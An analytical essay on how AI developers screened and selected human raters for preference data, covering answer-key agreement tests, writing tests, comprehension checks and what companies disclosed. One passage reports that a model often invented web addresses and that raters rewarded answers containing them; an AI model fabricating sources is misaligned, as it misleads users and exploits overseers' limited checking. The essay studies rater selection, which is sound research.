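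Rastogi and colleagues (2025) reported effect sizes in their study of images, and most were small. When people rated how harmful an image was to them, the probability that a Black rater would give a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The age difference is statistically significant but has no practical importance.

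Small average differences between groups can still change the verdict on particular items. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety evaluations by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They looked for images that the group would probably flag and the others would probably pass. Among the 450 images chosen to represent bias, they found 24 to 28 such images (about 5% to 6%) for each of the Black, South Asian and Latinx groups.

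Individuals within a group also vary a great deal. Movva and colleagues correlated each DICES rater's judgments with those of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. This resembles a screening test that uses GPT-4's judgments as the answer key. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.107 across all 112 raters, and between 0.075 and 0.132 within groups defined by race and gender. Knowing a rater's race and gender therefore did little to predict how well that person would match GPT-4. Movva and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in agreement with GPT-4, but warn that the dataset was too small to rule one out.

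When GPT-4 and most people disagreed, GPT-4 was often more lenient about advice and stricter about bias. It rated 27 conversations as safe that most people considered unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for advice, such as medical or legal advice, and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. GPT-4 rated another 21 as unsafe that most people considered safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had made a biased remark or failed to object strongly enough to one. A careful candidate who applied one of these standards would lose marks on a test marked by the other.

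### An answer key from one research team

The images in Rastogi and colleagues' study came from an earlier project in which five raters trained in safety policy had judged each one. This allows a comparison between an answer key written by a few trained people and the judgments of a broad pool. The policy raters missed many images that the broader pool considered harmful, especially images involving bias, but did better on explicit and violent images.

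This comparison probably exaggerates how much a small team misses, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately selected images that people disagreed about. For 366 of the 1,000, all five policy raters had said the image was safe and only the person who submitted it had called it unsafe. The high miss rate is therefore partly a result of how the images were selected. But the researchers used the same selection rule for all three kinds of content, so it doesn't obviously explain why the policy raters did worst on bias. They also had no information about the policy raters' backgrounds and couldn't separate the effect of background from that of policy training.

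Differences of this size would seldom decide whether somebody passed a test like OpenAI's. A candidate whose background led them to disagree with the answer key on 6% of items would lose two or three marks out of 40, and a 75% cutoff allows ten mistakes. Anyone rejected for disagreeing with the researchers' flags probably disagreed for other reasons as well.

The more serious limitation is that candidates get no credit for noticing something the researchers missed, because they are marked against the researchers' answer key. A candidate who recognises a slur none of the researchers has heard loses a mark, just like a candidate who misreads a harmless sentence. Only the question about cultural groups could bring in knowledge the researchers lacked.

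A developer could write the answer key differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) score raters against either the ratings of trained raters who follow guidelines or those of a crowd that excludes the person being scored. For each reference, they measure whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance that the item is unsafe, and whether the rater separates unsafe items from safe ones. A rater who does badly on both measures judges severity differently from the reference. That rater may be careless or may have a different view of what is harmful, and comparing their scores with the other reference can help to tell which.

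A guideline-based answer key suits Meta's test, because Meta wanted candidates to apply its rules. A crowd-based key suits OpenAI's definition better, because a developer can find out whether a text upsets people by asking them, and the researchers' own flags are only a guess at the result. A crowd also gives a percentage instead of a yes or no, so the developer can set aside items on which people are evenly split.

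Rastogi and colleagues paid each participant $22.50, and participants typically judged 55 images in a little over half an hour. At that rate, 30 people could judge a 40-item test for less than $700, before platform fees.

A crowd can still outvote the people who know most about an item. If only three of the 30 recognise a slur, the key will show that 10% of people object to it, and a candidate who flags it will lose a mark as before. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving members of a minority more weight when a text disproportionately affects them, although they were discussing training data, not screening. To do this for an answer key, a developer would have to recruit some of the 30 by background. Rastogi and colleagues recruited their participants by ethnicity, age and gender. It is unclear whether the legal limits on how OpenAI hired contractors would also have applied to a survey.

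## Writing quality as a selection criterion

Developers test candidates' writing for two reasons. Raters may have to write demonstrations, or the developer may believe that good writers are also better at choosing between answers. OpenAI and Meta tested writing for the first reason, which is easy to justify. Anthropic tested it for the second, which rests on an assumption that could be false.

### Raters who write demonstrations

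A language model trained on demonstrations learns their tone and grammar as well as their content, so clumsy prose is a fault in someone who writes them.

OpenAI gave rater candidates for InstructGPT a small set of sensitive prompts that called for nuanced replies. Researchers graded each reply from 1 to 7 and averaged the grades into a "demonstration score". Meta tested writing in three of its four tests for Llama 2. One was a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, and candidates had to score at least 90% on its first part to go on to the other two.

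| Developer | Task | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Answers to sensitive prompts | Average of 6 out of 7 (soft cutoff) |
| Meta | Timed test, part one | 90% |
| Meta | Timed test, parts two and three | Average of 4 |
| Meta | Two written answers in the 42-question test | 4 out of 5 |
| Meta | Written answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | Average above 4 |

OpenAI's test measured more than writing quality, because a candidate replying to a sensitive prompt also has to decide whether to answer and how much to say. Researchers who favoured a direct answer would presumably mark down a well-written refusal. The demonstration score is therefore partly another measure of agreement with researchers, even though there is no answer key.

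Sensitive prompts also made up only about 1% of the prompts for which raters wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, compared with 7% of those for ranking. The test makes sense if OpenAI cared most about mistakes on these prompts, or if hard prompts separate good candidates from mediocre ones. It is less useful for predicting how somebody would handle an ordinary request for an advertisement or a translation. Most demonstrations were also short. Those for prompts that raters had made up averaged 38 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), or roughly 30 words.

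Because the demonstration score is an average, a candidate can also meet the cutoff despite handling one sensitive prompt badly. For example, grades of 7, 7, 7 and 3 give a score of 6, which is enough. OpenAI could have caught this by setting a minimum grade for each answer.

Meta's final test let candidates choose their prompts, which favours people who know their own strengths. Suppose a candidate's answers to all 18 prompts would average 3.6, with a standard deviation of half a point. By picking the six best, this candidate would average about 4.1 and pass. Letting candidates choose may be acceptable if raters can also choose their prompts on the job, but if Meta assigned prompts on the job, the test overstated how well people would write.

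Meta also checked the demonstrations afterwards. Its content managers approved answers that followed the prompt and the guidelines and had no writing errors. They corrected small mistakes and rejected anything that needed major changes. Small writing errors were therefore unlikely to reach the model, but the entry tests must still have saved the managers a lot of editing.

### Writing tests also decide who compares answers

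OpenAI looked for people who did well on all its criteria, and Meta used one series of tests to select raters for its various tasks. Neither company describes a separate selection process for people who would only compare answers. A careful reader who wrote awkwardly could therefore be rejected and have no influence on the reward model.

The order of Meta's tests makes this worse. Meta lists the grammar section first, which suggests that it was part one. If so, a candidate who scored 88% on grammar was rejected before taking the reading comprehension test, though comprehension is surely closer to what a person needs to compare two answers.

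A developer could hire writers and judges separately. Anthropic did this for one evaluation, in which professional writers composed the assistant's side of some conversations and crowdworkers compared the writers' replies with those of Anthropic's model. Bai and colleagues report that the crowdworkers preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time, but warn that this result may not carry over to real-world tasks.

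### How Anthropic chose its crowdworkers

Anthropic trained its models without a stage of imitating raters' answers, so its crowdworkers didn't write demonstrations for the main training data, but it still checked their writing. Bai and colleagues conjectured that people who "wrote well and engaged the AI in more interesting discussions" are usually also better judges of helpfulness and harmlessness. They also found writing simpler and more intuitive to spot-check than people's choices. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be worth about as much as a smaller, intensively validated one.

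Anthropic first invited MTurk workers in the United States who held the platform's Masters qualification to talk with its models. The researchers assessed only the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who together had produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were. They didn't filter for agreement about which answer was more helpful or harmful. Those they approved became "select" workers, whom Anthropic invited to a shared chat channel and worked with for the rest of the project. Anthropic also hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

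The select group eventually had about 30 members, roughly half from each platform. Upwork's hourly pay made it easier to encourage very good conversations. MTurk workers, whom Anthropic paid by the task, were much faster and supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. A larger group of MTurk workers outside the select group mainly did the adversarial task of provoking bad behaviour from the model. The writing criterion therefore probably affected the helpfulness data more than the harmlessness data.

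The researchers first chose 20 people by how much they had written, then read their work to judge its quality. Someone who wrote two excellent conversations and then stopped would not have been among the 20.

Good writing could have improved Anthropic's data even if its select workers were no better than average at choosing between answers, because the workers' messages were the model's prompts. A worker who asks about tax law and sonnets exposes the reward model to more situations than one who keeps asking for recipes. Some Upwork workers could also edit one of the model's replies, and Anthropic recorded the edited version as better than the original, though this affected less than 10% of the data from the project's last phase.

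### Does 63% agreement count against the conjecture?

Anthropic later compared its crowdworkers' choices with its researchers' on about 320 samples and found average agreement of about 63%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with the agreement in OpenAI's projects.

They suspect that the sample was unusually difficult, since their reward model was also several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set. The sample was small too, so chance alone could move the figure by about five points in either direction.

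The paired answers may also have been close in quality. In about three fifths of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset, the same model wrote both answers. When both summaries came from the same finished model in OpenAI's summarization project, even OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. If two Anthropic researchers would also have agreed on 65% of these samples, there was little wrong with the crowdworkers' 63%. Bai and colleagues don't discuss how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with one another.

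A more basic difficulty is that the conjecture compares good writers with poor ones, while 63% is an average for a whole pool. That average is compatible with choosing good writers having helped, if the people Anthropic passed over would have scored 55% on the same samples, or having done harm, if they would have scored 70%.

Researcher agreement also may not have been the right standard, because Anthropic largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A crowdworker using their own definitions could disagree with the researchers without judging badly.

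More worryingly, Bai and colleagues report in the same paper that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. They didn't expect the workers to do much fact-checking, but they describe such links as probably one of the simplest lies to debunk. Anthropic even warned in its longer instructions that the model often made up websites. People chosen for sophisticated conversation evidently didn't always follow a link before rewarding the answer that contained it. But nobody compared them with worse writers, who may have been just as trusting.

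### When crowdworkers reviewed each other

Developers often check raters by giving everyone some items with gold labels, which are answers researchers have fixed in advance. This was difficult at Anthropic because each crowdworker held a different conversation, so the company instead had crowdworkers review each other's conversations, rating every pair of replies and the conversation as a whole.

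Agreement between a conversation's author and its reviewers was a poor guide to the conversation's quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, the better reply was harder to identify, so authors who often chose difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Anthropic also kept updating its models, which changed the difficulty from week to week.

To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose that author and reviewer typically agree on 80% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones.

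| Author | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Share of hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain topics | 80% | 60% | 20% | 76% |
| Difficult topics, same judgment | 80% | 60% | 70% | 66% |
| Difficult topics, better judgment | 85% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

The third author does better than the first on both kinds of pair but scores five points lower overall, because the two judged different mixes of pairs. Anthropic was looking for people like the third author, so filtering raters by agreement on their own conversations would have worked against its writing criterion. A fair comparison requires everyone to judge the same pairs.

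Anthropic then considered using people's performance as reviewers to estimate how good they were as authors, but the reviewer scores matched the researchers' own spot-checks of authors poorly. This is the closest the paper comes to testing the conjecture, because it compares how well people judged others' conversations with how well they wrote their own. If good writers were generally good judges, the two should have correlated.

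The result counts somewhat against the conjecture, but noisy measurements could also have produced it. When two measures are unreliable, the correlation between them shrinks:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_1 \times R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the measures' reliabilities, meaning the share of the variation in each that comes from real differences between people. If the true correlation between writing and judging is a strong 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.27, which is hard to distinguish from zero in a group of 30 people. Bai and colleagues describe their quality measures as noisy and give no figures for this comparison, so they could have missed a strong link.

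### Evidence from other rating tasks

The best support for Anthropic's idea comes from a task with right answers. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked MTurk workers to judge whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a particular place, and to explain their answers in writing. The guidelines let workers assume that national office-holders live in the country they serve, so a sentence that called Ian Khama Botswana's president counted.

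The researchers kept only workers whose typical explanation scored high enough on the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, a formula that estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

Individual accuracy rose from 58% to 78% when workers could reconsider their answers after reading arguments from people selected in this way. This gain combines the effects of the arguments and the selection. Drapeau and colleagues report that argument was moderately effective without the selection and more effective with it. Choosing people who wrote long explanations also worked well, though the researchers doubted it would carry over to other tasks. Selecting people with reading questions from the Law School Admission Test, which measure verbal skill more generally, gave inconsistent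 and unpromising results.

A worker's explanation of an answer may show whether they understood the rules, which a grammar test can't. But the readability formula doesn't measure that understanding, since it only counts words and syllables. "Presidents live in the country they govern" scores about 6. "The individual's presidential responsibilities necessitate residence in the aforementioned nation" gives the same reasoning in a much worse sentence and scores about 25.

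The result didn't hold up well in *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018), a successor to *MicroTalk* that three of the same four people worked on. *Cicero* tried the filter again on the same kind of question in pilot experiments, where it had limited effect and greatly reduced the number of available workers. *Cicero* replaced it with training that included test questions, so that workers learned the rules while they were being selected.

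School marks in English don't seem to predict much about how well people grade essays. *Happy Are Those Who Grade without Seeing* (2020) had eight people grade 48 essays and measured how closely their grades matched reference scores. The grader with the lowest mark in a high-school English exam (85%) and the one with the highest (96%) had the same agreement with the reference scores, 0.659 on a chance-corrected scale. Across all eight, the correlation between exam marks and agreement was −0.14, but with so few people, the true value could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. Seven of the eight had marks between 92% and 96%, so we can learn little from this group about people with weak English.

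*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a larger and more recent study, suggests that finding good raters may matter less than developers assume. It compared crowdworkers' classifications of 280 texts with those of three human coders. Contrary to the researchers' hypotheses, neither the crowdworkers' characteristics nor the time they spent did much to predict their agreement with the coders. The researchers conclude that quality depends mainly on the text and the coding rule. That conclusion fits tasks with explicit rules better than Anthropic's, where crowdworkers supplied much of the standard themselves.

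The evidence for a link between writing and judgment is thin, though none of this rules one out. A developer could test it cheaply. Candidates would write something, and graders who knew nothing else about them would score it. Each candidate would then judge the same set of answer pairs, with an error planted in one answer of each pair. If the better writers caught no more errors than the others, the developer could stop using writing to choose judges.

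Developers can also test judgment directly, without asking candidates to write anything. In *Eyes are the Windows to the Soul* (2018), a study of how people rate texts, candidates read a few passages, answered comprehension questions and graded the passages for organization and coherence. They failed if they called a good passage bad or a bad one good.

Another option is to estimate each person's reliability from the grades they give. *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs* (Piech et al., 2013) did this with 63,199 grades that students on online courses gave each other. Correcting for graders' biases and reliability made the final grades significantly more accurate. The method needs several people to grade the same work, which Anthropic's one-author conversations didn't provide.

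### Whom a polished-English filter leaves out

People who check writing can mistake style for intelligence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) presents the hypothesis that complex language leads raters to think a writer is knowledgeable and therefore correct. Linguists have studied similar effects in speech and call the underlying attitudes language ideology. The hypothesis concerns raters reading a model's answers, but it applies equally well to researchers reading a rater's messages. Anthropic's researchers selected on "sophistication", which makes this mistake easy to make.

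Selecting raters by their writing most obviously risks excluding people who write in a second language. Anthropic tried MTurk's international workers and found their data considerably worse, but Bai and colleagues say they relied on spot-checks and did not study this systematically. If those spot-checks assessed writing, as the checks used to choose select workers did, second-language writers would have looked worse regardless of how well they chose between answers.

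Some researchers exclude non-native English speakers outright. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) describes a comparison of machine-written stories that dropped raters who said they were not native speakers. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), researchers hired professional writers and writing teachers, all native speakers from North America. Expert writers are a natural choice for judging whether prose is bad, but a less obvious one for judging whether advice about a sick dog is useful.

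A native-speaker rule can exclude many competent people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) used 22 raters to judge whether one statement follows from another or from a picture, and removed one for poor performance. Nearly all of the remaining 21 came from non-English-speaking backgrounds, including Italian, German, Arabic and Bengali, so a native-speaker rule would have excluded almost all of them. On a six-point scale, they rated their English reading at 5.7 on average and their writing at 5.2. These ratings are self-reported and the gap is modest, but it is in the expected direction. A writing test will tend to underrate such raters for a job that consists mostly of reading.

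Raters who pass a writing test need not all be native speakers. Most of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Who passes depends on the pass mark and on what graders are told to look for. Graders told to ignore small grammatical slips and grade the content would pass many of the people whom Meta's 90% threshold probably excluded.

Anthropic's survey of its crowdworkers gives a rough picture of how its select workers differed from its general workers. Three of the 28 select workers who responded were 45 or older, compared with 45 of the 115 general workers, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance. Five of the 28 had no college degree, compared with 40 of the 115, but that difference could well be due to chance. The select group was 68% White, compared with 82% for the general group. About half of the select workers came from Upwork,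 while all the general workers came from MTurk, so the age gap may reflect the platforms rather than writing quality.

Screening out weaker writers could also affect which answers raters prefer. OpenAI told its raters to reward clear language and answers that addressed what the user meant to ask, even if the question was badly worded. Someone who struggles with formal English might be quicker to notice that an answer is hard to follow, or to recognise what a badly worded question meant. If a writing test removes most such people, the reward model will be trained on fewer comparisons in which the plainer answer wins. This is a guess about how they would choose, and a developer could check it by having people who failed the writing test compare a few hundred pairs.

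## Comprehension checks and monitoring in Sparrow and WebGPT

Unlike InstructGPT and Llama 2, Sparrow and WebGPT did not publish pass marks for raters' agreement with researchers. DeepMind taught Sparrow's raters the task, checked that they understood it and, for part of the work, asked them about one rule at a time. OpenAI gave WebGPT's raters a paid trial, then measured how often they agreed with the researchers during the work. Even without published pass marks, the researchers' preferences could affect whose judgments went into training.

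### How DeepMind prepared and checked its raters

DeepMind recruited raters through an online crowdsourcing platform that Glaese and colleagues don't name. Raters had to meet residence and language requirements and have a degree to judge which reply was better.

Sparrow's raters began with practice tasks that DeepMind's researchers had written by hand. DeepMind also wrote comprehension checks for choosing the best reply and for judging whether Sparrow had broken a rule. These checks were examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who understood the task. DeepMind used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. For the task of trying to make Sparrow break a rule, it asked raters some simple questions about the instructions.

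Glaese and colleagues don't report the number of checks, so it is unclear how demanding the pass mark was. If there were eight, a rater needed to get six right. A rater guessing whether Sparrow had broken a rule would pass about one time in seven, while a rater guessing which of four replies was best would pass less than 1% of the time.

Raters who understood the task still often disagreed. In Sparrow's main evaluation, two raters chose the same best reply out of three 67% of the time, excluding ties. Glaese and colleagues call this fairly low and say they want raters to agree more with each other and with experts. However, they describe no test of agreement with researchers in Sparrow's own data collection.

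DeepMind let raters skip any task or rule on well-being grounds without penalty. It also surveyed them after work that involved harmful language. In 12 of 533 surveys about provoking Sparrow, raters reported that the task had a worse effect on them than similar work without such language. Among those who judged finished conversations, 13 of 209 reported this.

Letting raters skip conversations is the decent thing to do, but it also affects who judges the most sensitive material. Raters read a finished conversation before deciding whether to judge it, so the people it upset most could skip it. If they would have judged it more harshly than those who stayed, the remaining ratings are too lenient. DeepMind also limited how much sensitive data it collected, gathering 4,302 ratings on the rule against claiming feelings or opinions but only 284 on the rule against sexual aggression. Sparrow didn't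 improve on several rules, including those against insults and stereotypes, and Glaese and colleagues suspect that having less data was one cause.

### One rule at a time

DeepMind wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, of which 22 are specific and one is a catch-all against harmful statements. Each rule, such as the one against pretending to have a body, is short enough to understand without reading the others. A rater trying to provoke Sparrow into breaking a rule saw only that rule, then rated whether Sparrow had followed it on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow".

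Whether a reply breaks a rule is a different question from whether it is the better reply. Suppose a user asks which shares to buy with £5,000, and one reply names a fund while another explains how funds work. A rater might well prefer the first because it answers the question, even though it breaks Sparrow's rule against financial advice, which permits only general discussion of investment. If both replies had named a fund, both would have broken the rule, but the rater could still have chosen the better one.

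When DeepMind trained a model only on raters' preferences, raters liked its replies much more, but it broke the rules more often. Many of the raters who compared replies had never worked on the rule tasks, so they could pick a rule-breaking reply without knowing it. Glaese and colleagues think this may be one reason Sparrow did not improve on the rules against medical and legal advice.

Specific rules also made raters more consistent. DeepMind had two raters judge each conversation under a general rule against harm and under specific harm rules. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.37 on whether Sparrow had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any of the specific ones. However, when raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

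An experiment on hate speech suggests that narrowing the question isn't enough by itself. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which collects people's own beliefs, from prescriptive annotation, which asks people to apply one belief set out in guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts.

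| Question | Guidance | Agreement between raters | Chance-corrected (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People who were asked about criteria but had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who were asked for their feelings. They seem to have relied on their own views. Sparrow's rules are about as brief as a short definition, so the practice tasks and their explanations may have given raters much of the guidance that detailed guidelines would provide.

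### Comparisons from an earlier project

Some of Sparrow's data came from raters who had passed an agreement test, because DeepMind reused comparisons from GopherCite, an earlier system that answers questions and supports each answer with a quotation. According to the GopherCite paper, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), DeepMind compared paid contractors' preferred answers with the researchers'. Contractors who matched on 85% of a quality-assurance set joined a pool of "super raters", who supplied all of GopherCite's training data.

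GopherCite supplied 23,412 of the 73,273 comparisons (32%) used to train Sparrow's preference reward models. That figure somewhat overstates its influence, because Sparrow's own raters often chose among three or four replies, and DeepMind split each choice into pairs of the winner and one loser. Counted in pairs, GopherCite's share is about 16%. If DeepMind reused the super raters' work, roughly a sixth to a third of Sparrow's preference data came from people selected for agreeing with researchers.

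### WebGPT's shared comparisons

OpenAI hired 10 contractors for WebGPT through Upwork, who supplied about 25% of the data, and 46 through the data vendor Surge AI, who supplied about 75%. The five most prolific contractors did about half the work, averaging about 10% each, compared with about 1% for each of the other 51. Most of the contractors had a degree. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the work and don't describe it as a requirement.

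WebGPT's raters received a video and a detailed instruction document. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, and OpenAI paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. The instructions asked raters to use their best judgment but gave them a rough order of priorities. Unsupported claims mattered most, followed by whether the answer dealt with the core question, and then by additional helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. Raters judged whether a claim was backed by a reliable reference or was common knowledge, and didn't have to research whether it was true.

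To monitor the work, the researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Raters agreed with researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. If a rater called a tie when the researcher had preferred one answer, it counted as half an agreement. A random guess between the two answers would score the same on average, so raters who were unsure had no reason to guess.

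The two rates were close, so a rater was about as likely to agree with a researcher as with another rater. The researchers may have had ordinary standards, or the raters may have picked up the researchers' standards from the instructions. Agreement rates can't show which explanation is right, or reveal assumptions that both groups share. Nakano and colleagues asked a version of WebGPT trained on demonstrations what a wedding looks like, and collected 64 answers. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. The researchers list their own viewpoints and the contractors' among the possible causes of this pattern.

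Nakano and colleagues don't report any consequence for raters who scored badly on the shared comparisons. The entry trial lasted only a few hours, so it can't have included all hundred comparisons, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each.

If OpenAI turned people away, it probably did so during or after the trial, when it checked their work by hand. Nakano and colleagues don't state the standard for passing. They mention people who "dropped out" after the trial or soon afterwards, but it's unclear whether those people chose to leave. A researcher who checks a comparison by hand will usually have an opinion about which answer is better, so the trial could have selected for agreement with the researchers even if nobody calculated an agreement rate. Anthropic's spot-checks of conversations could have favoured a particular style in a similar way.

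OpenAI also looked for problems it could fix without removing anyone. It asked established raters what shortcuts, if any, they had found for the task. Raters could originally flag questions that made no sense or should not be answered, but OpenAI thought they were overusing the flags and eventually dropped the flags from the task.

### A conversation the researchers argued about

One Sparrow conversation shows how a question about understanding differs from one about taste. A user asked Sparrow for help finding a boyfriend, then said they would like someone kind and caring, like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love, and that the user was looking for a man but it was clearly not a male.

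DeepMind's researchers discussed whether this was a good reply. One objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague answered that Sparrow had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, which the user had said, and the objector agreed. Another researcher noticed that "not a male" leaves open whether Sparrow has some other gender. Glaese and colleagues conclude that the reply followed the rule under discussion but may have broken another.

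A developer could write a good comprehension question about this conversation by asking whether Sparrow would have broken the rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user if it had called the user "she". The answer is yes, because the user hadn't mentioned their gender and men look for boyfriends too. A rater can work this out from the rule even if they think the rule is fussy.

The developer might ask whether Sparrow's playful reply is better than one saying only that it is a computer program and can't date anybody. Some people would enjoy the playful reply and others would find it evasive. If both replies comply with Sparrow's rules, the developer can only mark candidates against its own choice, so the question tests agreement with the developer.

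The question the researchers argued about, whether Sparrow had assumed the user's gender, is harder to classify. The answer "no" is defensible, and everyone seems to have accepted it in the end. But DeepMind wanted checks whose answers would be clear to anyone who had understood the task, and a researcher on the project got this one wrong at first.

### When a comprehension check tests agreement

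Someone who disagrees with the researchers should be able to pass a comprehension check by working out the expected answers from the instructions. A question that requires raters to share or guess the researchers' taste tests agreement rather than understanding, even if the developer calls it a comprehension check.

DeepMind used both rule checks and preference checks, and rule checks usually meet this standard more easily. A preference check can still be fair if one reply is nonsense or answers a different question, since nobody who read the task sensibly would prefer that reply. But if both replies answer the question, and one is warmer while the other is shorter, the choice of correct answer is a matter of taste.

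Sparrow's practice tasks showed raters the "expert choice" and the reasons for it. A rater with different taste could therefore learn what the researchers liked, pass the checks, and then choose by their own taste in the real work. In that case, the checks would have measured how well the rater could predict the researchers' choices.

A screening test can include a few questions that depend on taste without failing careful raters. Suppose that two of the eight checks in the earlier hypothetical test, which has a 75% pass mark, depend on taste. A rater who disagrees with the researchers on both but gets the other six right still passes. If three checks depend on taste and the rater disagrees on all of them, they score 63% and the developer discards all their data. With this pass mark, a rater who understands the task can still fail if more than a quarter of the questions depend on taste.

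WebGPT's instructions raise a similar problem about sources. Nakano and colleagues call their rules for rating a source's trustworthiness "difficult judgment calls", and don't expect everyone to agree with them. A rater who distrusts a newspaper that the instructions treat as reliable can still correctly answer a question about how the instructions rate it. But if the question asks whether the newspaper is reliable, that rater would be marked wrong for answering honestly.

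The wording of a check matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same things differently when asked a factual question than when asked to judge whether something breaks a rule. A developer could test its own checks with a similar comparison, asking half the raters which reply the instructions favour and the other half which reply they prefer. If nearly everyone gives the expected answer under the first wording but many miss it under the second, the ordinary check, which uses the second wording, is rejecting people who understood the instructions.

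Written rules also contain preferences. DeepMind decided that Sparrow shouldn't give medical advice, although plenty of users would like some. Röttger and colleagues argue that explicit guidelines at least let people see and challenge the chosen belief, which is harder when the belief appears only in an answer key. Raters can also apply a rule they would not have chosen, so someone who would take medical advice from a chatbot can still recognise when Sparrow has given it.

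## What developers publish about selection and what they leave out

OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta all published pass marks for at least one of their screening tests. It is hard to tell from a pass mark alone how a test changed the pool of raters, because a mark of 75% could exclude almost all applicants or almost none, depending on the questions and who applied.

### Eight facts about a screening test

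The pass rate is the most useful missing number, because it limits how much a test can change the pool of raters. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants hold a view that the test penalises. If the developer rejects only ten people, at least 20 of the remaining 90 hold that view. If the developer rejects 90, there could be nobody left who holds it. OpenAI hired about 40 people for InstructGPT but didn't publish how many applied, so readers can't tell how much its test could have changed the pool.

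Allowing retakes lowers a test's effective standard. In the earlier example of a 40-question test, a second attempt with fresh questions raises a candidate's chance of passing from 11% to 21% if their true agreement with the researchers is 70%, and from 59% to 83% if it is 80%. Meta may have allowed something similar, because Touvron and colleagues describe people who did well enough on the last test as having "passed the training", and people can often repeat training.

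Developers have good reason to keep test questions private while they are hiring, because candidates could study them. That concern mostly ends with the project, and it never applied to the number of applicants or the pass rate.

The table shows which of eight facts each developer disclosed. "Partly" means the developer gave some of the information, such as the kind of questions but not the questions themselves. "No" means the developer left the fact out of its description of how it chose raters.

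| Fact | InstructGPT | WebGPT | Anthropic | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of applicants | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Pass rate | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Test items | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Who set the answers or judged the work | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pass mark | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retakes | No | No | No | No | No |
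| Differences in pass rate between groups | No | No | No | No | No |
| Whether the people tested made the comparisons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Of the five, only Anthropic gives numbers that allow even a rough estimate of the pass rate. It assessed its roughly 20 most prolific MTurk workers, and about half of its 30 or so select workers came from MTurk. That suggests around three quarters passed, if nobody joined or left the group later.

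No developer compares pass rates between groups. OpenAI surveyed only the people it had hired. Anthropic's survey included its general workers, but it had never assessed most of them, so the differences between them and the select workers aren't differences in pass rate. To compare pass rates, a developer would have to ask applicants about their backgrounds. It could keep the answers from whoever made the hiring decisions and match them to the results afterwards.

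### Who took Meta's tests?

Llama 2 is marked "partly" in the last row because the scope of Meta's tests is disputed. In *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of what developers publish about training on human feedback, Chalkidis (2025) links all four tests to writing demonstrations, but considers it unknown whether the raters who compared responses also took them.

Meta's wording suggests that it used the tests to screen the annotators who compared answers as well as those who wrote demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues write that they used the tests to select annotators for "our different data collection tasks". The appendix that contains this phrase opens by naming two kinds of data, demonstrations and the preferences that trained the reward model. Two of the four tests also required candidates to rank answers, which someone who only writes demonstrations never has to do.

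The layout of the appendix supports Chalkidis. Just before describing the tests, Touvron and colleagues cover how to write answers, what kinds of content to avoid, and how content managers corrected the finished text, all of which concern written work. Three of the four tests involved writing, and the last consisted only of writing. Touvron and colleagues don't mention a test where they explain how Meta collected comparisons.

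Meta also had a financial reason to use a shorter screening process for comparison raters. It collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons, or about 51 comparisons per demonstration. At five minutes each, half the WebGPT average, the comparisons alone would have kept more than 100 people busy full-time for six months. Marking several written answers by hand for every applicant would have been expensive. However, these raters also wrote their own prompts, so Meta had some reason to check their writing.

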